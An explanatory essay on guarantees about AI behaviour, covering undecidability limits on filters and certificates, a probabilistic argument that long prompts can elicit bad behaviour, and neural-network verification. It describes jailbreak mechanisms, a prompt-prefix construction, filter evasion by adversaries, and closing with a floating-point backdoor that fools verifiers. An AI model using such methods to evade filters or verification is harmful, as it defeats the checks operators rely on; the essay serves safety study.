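# Guarantees on AI Behaviour: All Inputs or Some, and When Retraining Is Needed

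## What does it mean to guarantee how a model behaves?

A behavioural guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system's outputs or actions satisfy a stated condition on a stated set of inputs, backed by evidence that others can check. Engineers give comparable guarantees for aircraft controllers, medical devices and some computer programs. Systems built on neural networks are harder to guarantee because training, rather than a programmer, determines most of what they do, and many accept almost any text as input. Researchers therefore use several kinds of guarantee, which differ in how many inputs they cover and how much doubt they leave. Two practical questions recur: when a guarantee can cover every possible input, and when an operator can get the guarantee it needs without retraining the model.

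### The model as a function

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Engineers call one such computation a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until an end marker comes up. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a tool for bounding how often a model breaks a rule, write the probability of a whole response y = t1 t2 … tn to an input x as the product of the steps:

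M(y | x) = P(t1 | x) × P(t2 | x, t1) × … × P(tn | x, t1, …, tn−1)

A model maps each input to a probability distribution over outputs, so the same question can get an acceptable answer one time and an unacceptable answer the next, even when nothing has changed.

The weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that determine this function. Training adjusts them step by step to fit data, and they usually stay fixed after release. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the input and the weights during a forward pass. The prompt is the text the network receives: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any documents the software adds. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Retraining means any change to the weights by further optimisation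 on data, from a brief fine-tuning run to training from scratch.

### Four forms of guarantee

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The model reads the shop's instructions, the order record and the customer's messages, and it can call a payment tool with an amount. The shop's one firm rule is that the assistant must never issue a refund above 100 dollars.

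A guarantee about this rule has four parts. The behaviour property is the condition, here that no payment call exceeds 100 dollars. The covered set contains the inputs for which someone has shown that the property holds. The strength is either worst-case, with no exceptions in the covered set, or statistical, with a limit on how often failures occur. The assumptions are what must be true for the evidence to apply, such as the shop running the same weights and sampling settings that the testers examined.

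Let v(x) be the probability that the model's output violates the property on input x. The usual guarantees then take four forms, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Form | In symbols | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | v(x) = 0 for every x | No text of any length, in any language, leads to a refund above 100 dollars |
| Every input in a set S | v(x) = 0 for every x in S | No request through the shop's web form, which offers twelve complaint reasons and no free text, leads to a refund above 100 dollars |
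| Failure probability at most ε under a distribution D | the average of v(x), with x drawn from D, is at most ε | Among conversations like last month's, at most 1 in 10,000 leads to a refund above 100 dollars |
| Each of n tested inputs | the observed outputs for x1, …, xn all comply | In 5,000 test conversations the assistant issued no refund above 100 dollars |

A guarantee over every input implies the other three, but those three are less strictly ranked than the table suggests. A guarantee over S yields a statistical one only to the extent that real inputs fall inside S. If S holds 99 percent of the probability under D, the failure rate under D is at most 1 percent. A proof about the web form is of little use to a shop whose customers mostly write emails. A statistical guarantee can hold even if one odd sentence produces a 5,000-dollar refund every time, as long as ordinary customers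 hardly ever write it. But a dishonest customer has every reason to look for that sentence.

The test record is weaker still. Because the model samples its outputs, one compliant answer to x1 does not even show that v(x1) = 0. A record without violations supports a claim about untested conversations only with a further assumption, usually that the testers drew their cases at random from D.

The zeros in the first two rows need a qualification. Language models as usually built give every token some probability above zero, however minuscule. A bare model that samples from its full distribution could therefore in principle write any string, including a payment call for 5,000 dollars. One way out is to have the software always pick the likeliest token. Another is to replace v(x) = 0 by a small bound that must hold on every input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain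 Certification in LLMs*, take the second course, with off-topic answers from customer-support bots among their motivating cases. Their certificate requires, for every input x and every forbidden response y,

M(y | x) ≤ ε

which is worst-case over inputs and probabilistic over outputs. They also work out how small ε has to be. A service that handles 10 requests a second, and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, needs ε of about one in a billion. The 1 in 10,000 of the table would give the same service about 86 excessive refunds a day. Even the billionth is somewhat generous, because the certificate bounds each forbidden response separately. A long list of forbidden responses, each below the limit, can add up to a good deal more.

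How often a model fails is easy to confuse with how confident we can be in an estimate of that rate, and Wadhwa and colleagues keep the two separate. For a single prompt, their tool computes upper and lower limits on the chance of a compliant response, and these limits are certain, given the model's output probabilities. For a whole distribution of prompts, they have to sample, so the result comes with a confidence level. They report with 95 percent confidence that, for every model and task they examined, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, meaning that the chance of a compliant response was below a chosen threshold. The 42 percent figure could be wrong if their sample of prompts was unlucky, but this would not affect the limits for each individual prompt.

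*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and ranks the evidence for safety on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1. A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero, is at level 9, and the paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. It criticises testing for relying on assumptions that nobody controls. For example, if an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the figure may no longer hold.

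### The order of quantifiers

Operators can also influence a model without touching its weights, for example by rewriting its instructions. Anything of this sort is a control input, written u. Two claims about control inputs look alike and differ a great deal:

- For every input x there is a control input u that makes the output comply.
- There is a control input u that makes the output comply for every input x.

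Suppose the shop has drafted two system prompts. Under the first, the assistant always respects the cap with customers who write in English but sometimes exceeds it with those who write in Portuguese. Under the second, the reverse happens. If every customer writes in English or Portuguese, the weaker claim is true because each customer has a prompt that works. The stronger claim is false because neither prompt works for everyone. The shop needs the stronger claim to be true, since it has to install a prompt before it knows who will write. It could add a component that detects the language and switches prompts, but the guarantee would then depend on that component choosing correctly for every input.

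The stronger claim fails exactly when every available system prompt has some customer message that defeats it, and the weaker claim can still hold when this happens. So if the shop shows, case by case, that the right wording would have produced the right behaviour, it learns very little about what an attacker could do against one fixed wording.

The distinction matters in work on controllability, which borrows its vocabulary from control theory. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call a model controllable on a set of outputs if, after some number of dialogue turns, every starting prompt can reach every output in the set by some sequence of control inputs. The number of turns is the same for all starting prompts, but the control inputs may differ, so this is the weaker order. Cheng and colleagues explicitly leave aside how to choose the right inputs. It also matters who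 supplies them. If the control inputs are the customer's own messages, the shop wants a 500-dollar refund to be unreachable.

The same issue arises with distributions. A bound on failures under one named D is a weaker claim than a bound that holds for every D. The latter is a worst-case guarantee, because D may put all its weight on a single input x, so v(x) must stay below ε for every x.

### Model and system

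So far "the assistant" has meant both a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and 37 academic studies selected from 896. It found that official definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" are often ambiguous, particularly about where the model ends and the system begins. For present-day neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under these definitions, the weights belong to the model, while a stored system prompt and a document database belong to the system. The user's message and the activations belong to neither, since they exist only while the system runs. The European Commission's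 guidance on the EU's AI Act likewise treats an AI agent as typically an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The refund assistant is a system by either account.

The shop could therefore want a guarantee that the model never writes a payment call above 100 dollars, or a guarantee that the shop never pays out more than 100 dollars. The payment service can enforce the payout limit by refusing larger amounts, whatever the model writes. Even if the model never writes a call above 100 dollars, the shop could still overpay if the payment software reads 9,000 cents as 9,000 dollars.

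Whether the model alone or the whole system matters more depends partly on who holds the weights. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove the filters around it, which is one reason Wadhwa and colleagues study the model on its own. The certificate that Emde and colleagues prove holds for a model combined with a step that rejects suspect answers, but not for the model alone. Courts have also had to distinguish the model from the system around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court found the system's developers at fault because, it reasoned, components outside the underlying model had elicited the content.

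Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that most safety questions cannot be answered at the level of the model. In their example, a phishing email reads like an ordinary email, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Their argument mainly concerns misuse, and they allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects to so general a claim, since some interventions do make sense at the model level. The refund cap fits the reply better, because the amount is visible in the model's own output. A rule against refunding customers who never sent the goods back is closer to the phishing case,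 because the model cannot determine whether the goods were returned unless the order record shows it.

Operators have four main places to intervene on a model's behaviour, and each has a different effect on guarantees that they already hold.

- They can change the text around the model. A proof over every input to the model survives a new system prompt, because the prompt is part of the input. A test record collected under the old prompt does not carry over.
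- They can change the activations while the model runs, a technique known as steering. The weights stay the same, but the function from inputs to outputs does not, so a proof about the unsteered network no longer applies.
- They can change a few weights, by a small computed edit aimed at known faults.
- They can change all the weights by retraining. Earlier evidence then describes a different model, unless someone shows which parts of it carry over.

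Filters and action monitors check text or actions from outside the model and don't change any of these. They can make the guarantee for the whole system differ from the guarantee for the model alone.

### Properties that resist exact statement

A program can check the refund cap with one line of code that compares the amount in the payment call with 100. This caps each refund separately, so three refunds of 90 dollars on the same order all comply. A shop that wants a limit per order has to write that rule instead.

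It is hard to specify precisely what "the assistant never misleads a customer" requires. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and they note that a rule against lying raises similar problems. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed mathematical model of that world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs, which is difficult for models whose workings are opaque. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. The same problems arise when the shop's assistant says "your money should arrive within five days", since its truth depends on the customer's bank and its effect on what the customer takes "should" to mean. Checking for false statements would not be enough either.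 Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about fifty times the impact of false ones.

In practice, researchers substitute something that a program can check. Wadhwa and colleagues use an "oracle", a deterministic procedure that reads a complete response and returns yes or no. It can be a simple string match or a trained classifier. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that every guarantee they give is relative to the chosen oracle. Nobody can list every forbidden response either, so Emde and colleagues measure their certificate on a finite sample of them. If the shop proved that a classifier for misleading answers would never flag its assistant, the assistant could still mislead customers whenever the classifier failed to recognize a misleading answer.

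The stand-in may also track human judgement well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable for a system with strong planning abilities. They think the problem is somewhat easier when the specification is written for the whole system. Engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe, for instance, without being able to define correct object recognition. The shop could similarly require that every statement about refund dates come word for word from a list its lawyers have approved. A program can check that rule exactly, but the assistant would have no answer about dates whenever a customer's case is missing from the list.

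## Does mathematics rule out a guarantee over all inputs?

A program can check a finished reply against the refund cap or the lawyers' list. A guarantee over every input is harder, because someone has to establish before deployment what the system will do with text that nobody has written yet. Several papers argue that such a guarantee is mathematically impossible, building on theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s about computer programs. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than some of the papers suggest.

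### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that can take any program and any input and determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called D. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then loops forever if D predicts that G will finish, and finishes if D predicts that G will loop. D would be wrong about G in both cases. Mathematicians call a question undecidable if no procedure gets every case right in finite time.

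Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

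To see how this bears on AI, consider the setting of Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A gatekeeper receives short programs written by an AI assistant and has to approve or reject each one by examining its code. The rule is that no program may ever open the safe. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program that first runs M on w internally, without touching the safe, and opens the safe if M finishes.
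3. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes on w.
4. A gatekeeper that judged every such program correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such gatekeeper exists.

A program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe if it succeeds is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. The conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It remains unproved, though nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Anyone who proved that this program never opens the safe would also have proved the conjecture.

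In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI models. They conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a non-trivial condition on its outputs. This does not rule out proving that a particular model meets such a condition.

### When an exact filter exists

Most operators want a filter that stops bad outputs and lets good ones through; they don't need a verdict on arbitrary source code. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what the classical theorems imply for such filters. They treat a model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finished string, and a policy as a set B of forbidden strings. A filter takes the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict. It is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive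 if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model can emit every finite string, given some prompt and some seed. Under that assumption:

- An exact filter exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some procedure can tell for every string, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.
- If B is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

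A procedure that decides B is itself an exact filter. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact filter and wants to know whether a string w is forbidden. They can run the model on all prompts and seeds in a fixed order until it emits w, which must happen eventually because the model can emit every string. They then give the filter w and the prompt that produced it. The filter is exact, so its answer is correct, and the search and filter together decide B. If a filter erred on only finitely many strings, adding a list of corrections would still give a procedure that decides B.

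Whether an exact filter can exist therefore depends on the policy, and neither better engineering nor using a second language model as the filter can change the answer. The refund cap is decidable, and so is any finite list of banned phrases. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of ordinary arithmetic is undecidable, although it becomes decidable for arithmetic with addition alone. A policy that forbids exactly the programs that would do something harmful when run is also undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead their reader to a harmful act, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion. They also prove a parallel theorem for monitors that watch a program's actions as it runs, where exact enforcement is often easier.

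Sound filters are still possible, because the theorem only rules out a filter that is both sound and permissive. A filter that blocks everything is sound. If the forbidden act is a payment, a filter that passes only programs with no loops and no payment calls is also sound. When the policy is undecidable, though, a sound filter must block infinitely many permitted outputs. The second filter, for example, would reject a harmless program that uses a loop to sort a customer list.

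A filter that wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted outputs can still do so rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, and any small δ, there is a sound filter that wrongly blocks a permitted output with probability below δ. The filter passes the permitted outputs in a finite set that carries more than 1 − δ of the probability, and blocks everything else. Somebody has to know which outputs in the set are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can determine this for every finite set. But a lawyer can check a shop's 500 standard replies in a week or two.

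A filter that is accurate only on average gives much less protection against someone who looks for its errors. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use: the chance that the user is an adversary, times the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, times the smallest loss such an output causes. If one conversation in 1,000 is with a fraudster, who succeeds half the time and takes at least 5,000 dollars, the shop loses at least 2.50 dollars per conversation on average. Good accuracy with honest customers doesn't lower that figure. A sound filter reduces the bound to zero because it lets no forbidden output through.

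### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle asks what a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check, could establish about a program. A violation is easy to certify. If a program opens the safe at step 4,000, the number 4,000 is the certificate, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Compliance is harder to certify because the program must never open the safe, and "never" covers infinitely many steps. Some safe programs can be certified, such as one that contains no instruction for opening the safe, but no sound system of certificates covers every safe program.

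He proves this by constructing a safe program that a sound system cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the system certified it, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. A sound system therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates, so a longer rulebook doesn't avoid the problem. For some rules, such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", we can't in general confirm compliance or even a violation, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

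If there is a time limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can always decide whether a program opens the safe within it, by running the program in isolation for T steps and watching. But a checker that is right about every program must spend roughly the whole T steps on at least one program. Pérez-Acle again builds a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict arrives well before the limit, the program still has time to make it false. Finite memory also makes every question about a machine decidable, because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states, but the worst cases can take on the order of 2^m steps.

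Pérez-Acle studied how often an ordinary program would cause this trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and left out those he could not classify. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a 64-step test missed only two programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He then tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that ran its program for the full time limit classified it correctly.

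These results suggest that the inputs that prevent a guarantee are ones an attacker would construct, rather than typical ones. However, random instruction sequences are not much like the code that a language model writes, and Pérez-Acle warns that other populations would give different rates. The simulations give an operator some reassurance about accidents but little about attackers.

Both this paper and the one by Amer and colleagues are preprints. Since they rely on classical theorems and mostly short proofs, I expect mathematical errors to matter less than how well the assumptions fit real systems.

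### One model and finitely many inputs

Undecidability applies to infinite collections of cases. For one model and one property, the answer is either yes or no, and someone may be able to prove it. Suppose the software around a model's last layer sets the probability of the token that opens a payment call to zero. A one-line proof then shows that no prompt leads to a payment call. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a single method that works for every program.

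Melo and colleagues propose building the guarantee into the architecture from the start and requiring that the model always reach a final state in finitely many steps. Gumbau Mezquita, whose paper is also a preprint, objects that this is not enough. He accepts that a fixed finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may be intractable. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every true claim about all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all finite systems, because its next version could be any of them.

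The objection has some force for a system that may turn into anything, but less for a language model whose weights stay fixed after release. A developer could also accept only successors that come with a proof of safety. Like a sound filter, this rule would reject some safe successors along with the unsafe ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which seems right, but many operators would gladly accept that sacrifice.

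Real models also accept only a limited amount of text at once, the context window. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 positions. The number of full-length inputs is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

and shorter inputs add only about a thousandth of one percent. The input set is finite, so in principle someone could test every member, and the undecidability theorems do not apply. In practice, a machine that tested 10^18 inputs a second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10^35 of them. Any proof over all inputs has to deal with enormous sets of inputs at once, which is what verification methods try to do.

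Limits on output length matter in the same way. Amer and colleagues note that if a model's outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact filter exists even for a policy that is undecidable in general. No algorithm can construct that filter for every possible limit, but this doesn't rule out constructing it for a particular limit. How much computation a filter needs is a separate question, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) derives limits on efficient prompt filters from cryptographic assumptions.

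Some impossibility arguments depend on prompts having unlimited length, though they don't emphasize this. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that if a system has any harmful prompts, it has infinitely many. If there were finitely many, one of them would be the longest. But one could make a longer harmful prompt by starting with a harmless request about the weather, then adding an instruction to ignore that request, then the original prompt. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the longest harmful prompt may already fill the window, leaving no room for the extra text, so the proof fails. The proof also assumes that the extra text never changes how the system responds.

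### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

A different line of argument uses probability and has nothing to do with undecidability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called behaviour expectation bounds. It gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measures a model by the expected score of its next sentence. The framework then splits the model's distribution over text into two components:

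P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training may make α tiny. But a prompt s changes the weights, by the same rule that updates the odds of a hypothesis when evidence comes in:

odds of P₋ after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt consists of sentences that P₋ would be much likelier to write than P₊, each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by a factor of about e^β, where β measures how far apart the two components are. Enough sentences overcome any starting weight above zero. The main theorem states that some prompt of

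(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the expected score within ε of the bad component's level, or below it.

Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, safety training that makes the bad component much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. Wolf and colleagues estimate that for Llama models, log 1/α could lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log 1/α = 20, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough to bring it out. Training that made the component a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences to the attack, and sampling 100 answers and keeping the best would add about one. A protective system prompt helps in proportion to its length, and in a conversation the model's refusals also mean the user has to write more.

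Wolf and colleagues also tried this on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a trained model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences to prompt the original. The original began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the original model contains a component like the fine-tuned copy.

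The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, though it is usually summarised as showing that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be brought out. The bad component must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and it must stay distinguishable from the good one however long the text grows. If a model ignores its prompt and has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a forbidden sentence at each step, no prompt can make that sentence likelier. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component of fixed weight that persists in misbehaving. Giving every token some probability, however small, is therefore not enough to make a language model vulnerable in this way. A model that has learned to imitate malicious characters from internet text more plausibly meets the assumptions, and jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character fit the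 theory well.

The certificate of Emde and colleagues shows another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If a cap like theirs holds for all the forbidden responses together, no prompt can make them likely. However, they need their rejection step to secure the cap, and Wolf and colleagues study the model alone. Wolf and colleagues also mention limiting prompt length as a possible safeguard, but this looks unpromising. With β = 5 and a limit of 1,000 sentences, the theorem still guarantees a successful prompt unless α is below about 10^−2,170. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so showing that a prompt can produce a long harmful answer would need a separate argument.

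Later work has tended to repeat the conclusion without its conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, takes the result to imply that methods which weaken bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety against jailbreaks. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue similarly that training which only reweights a model's possible outputs never makes any of them impossible. As they gave the filters around several models more computation, the measured rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the outputs still counted as harmful could be harmless text containing those words.

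Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) test the reweighting idea more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They modelled how a language model's behaviour changes as its prompt fills with examples, using separate terms for the initial weight of a behaviour and for how well the model knows it. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training and found that training had lowered the initial weight of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to pick it up again from examples. Wolf and colleagues would predict this result, but the support is not decisive because other curves fit some of the data about as well.

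In experiments that complicate the pessimistic reading, Arora and colleagues trained small networks on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. A little fine-tuning mostly changed how much weight the networks initially gave each source, but enough of it suppressed the other sources even when the prompt was full of examples from them. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning. The largest had about 114 million parameters, roughly a seventieth as many as the Llama model.

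## On which sets of inputs can behaviour be proved?

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, so a proof has to cover whole regions of inputs at once. Programs that do this have existed for nearly a decade, mostly for small networks whose inputs are numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightness.

### Bounding a whole region

Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

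y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, pushes the range of x through the network one operation at a time:

1. x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
3. y is at most the largest first term minus the smallest second term, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

The bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.8. The first term reaches 1 only when x = 1, where the second term is 0.5. Plain intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

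A ReLU unit is a straight line on either side of its kink, so a verifier can split the problem at x = 0.5:

- If x is in [0, 0.5], the second unit is off. Then y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is in [0.5, 1], both units are on. Then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The true maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds for every real number between 0 and 1. The split helps this much only because we kept the formulas in x. With plain intervals, the second case would again give an upper bound of 1.

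Bound propagation carries such formulas through the network and can often avoid the split. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least a × z, so here

y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5)

With a = 0 this gives the useless bound of 1. With a = 0.5 it gives 0.75, which is good enough, and with a = 1 it gives exactly 0.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

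A verifier can also split the input range. In the example, plain intervals succeed on each of the pieces [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1]. But splitting each of d inputs into four parts makes 4^d boxes, which is 1,024 for five inputs and about 10^1,849 for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. Verifiers therefore usually split on the units instead when the inputs are images.

### Why exact verification is hard

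Splitting on units can produce up to 2^n cases, because each of n units can be on or off. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limits solvers that treat every combination as a separate case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that splits only when necessary, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

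Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe there is none. The classic example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". A ReLU network can encode that question:

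1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For the clause above, one unit computes ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C). With inputs of 0 or 1, it gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. The second output adds up ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) over all the variables. It is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

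The property "the first output stays below 1 whenever the second is 0" fails exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built on this principle to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Half of them were built from lists of clauses known to have no solution.

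The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and behaviour may be much easier to prove for a network trained for a practical job. The annual competition gives the best public evidence of how much easier.

### Aircraft networks and larger ones

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

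One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. "Straight ahead" and "approaching" are defined as ranges of the five inputs, so a proof covers every real-valued combination within those ranges. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of this kind and found inputs that violated others. Some of their runs took days, and a few never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

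These proofs cover far more than the inputs near tested cases, but they concern only the advice. To conclude that two aircraft will not collide, an engineer also needs to know that the sensors are accurate and that the aircraft responds to the advice in time.

The competition's other tasks show how the set of inputs shrinks as networks grow:

| Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Set of inputs in the claim |
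|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Boxes of flight situations |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variants of one sentence |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image |
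| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image |

The main track had 3,373 tasks, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. This is impressive, but it isn't a success rate for large networks, because nearly a third of the tasks came from the sentence classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 tasks came from the 138-million-parameter network, and a task that varies a single pixel is much easier than the size of the network suggests.

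The verifier α,β-CROWN can run out of time even on networks trained to be provable. In a test on six such image classifiers, it had 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 claims about single images, and it did not finish 2,994 of them. For the worst network, it did not finish 14 percent of the claims. That network classified 85 percent of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60 percent that the classification was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

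Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second and was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 tasks and does not appear in the table of errors. But a competition only tests a verifier, so a clean record does not prove that the verifier is always correct. The organisers want future tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker.

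### Proofs that fail on real computers

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers round. The common float32 format represents every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216 exactly, but it can't represent 16,777,217. So the sum

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216

comes out as 0, because the computer rounds the bracket down. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 last, it gets the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors often add the terms of a sum in whatever order is fastest, and the order can differ between machines.

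A malicious designer can exploit this. Suppose one part of a network computes the sum above, and another part switches on harmful behaviour when the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the harmful behaviour never switches on, even though it always does on a machine that adds in the wrong order.

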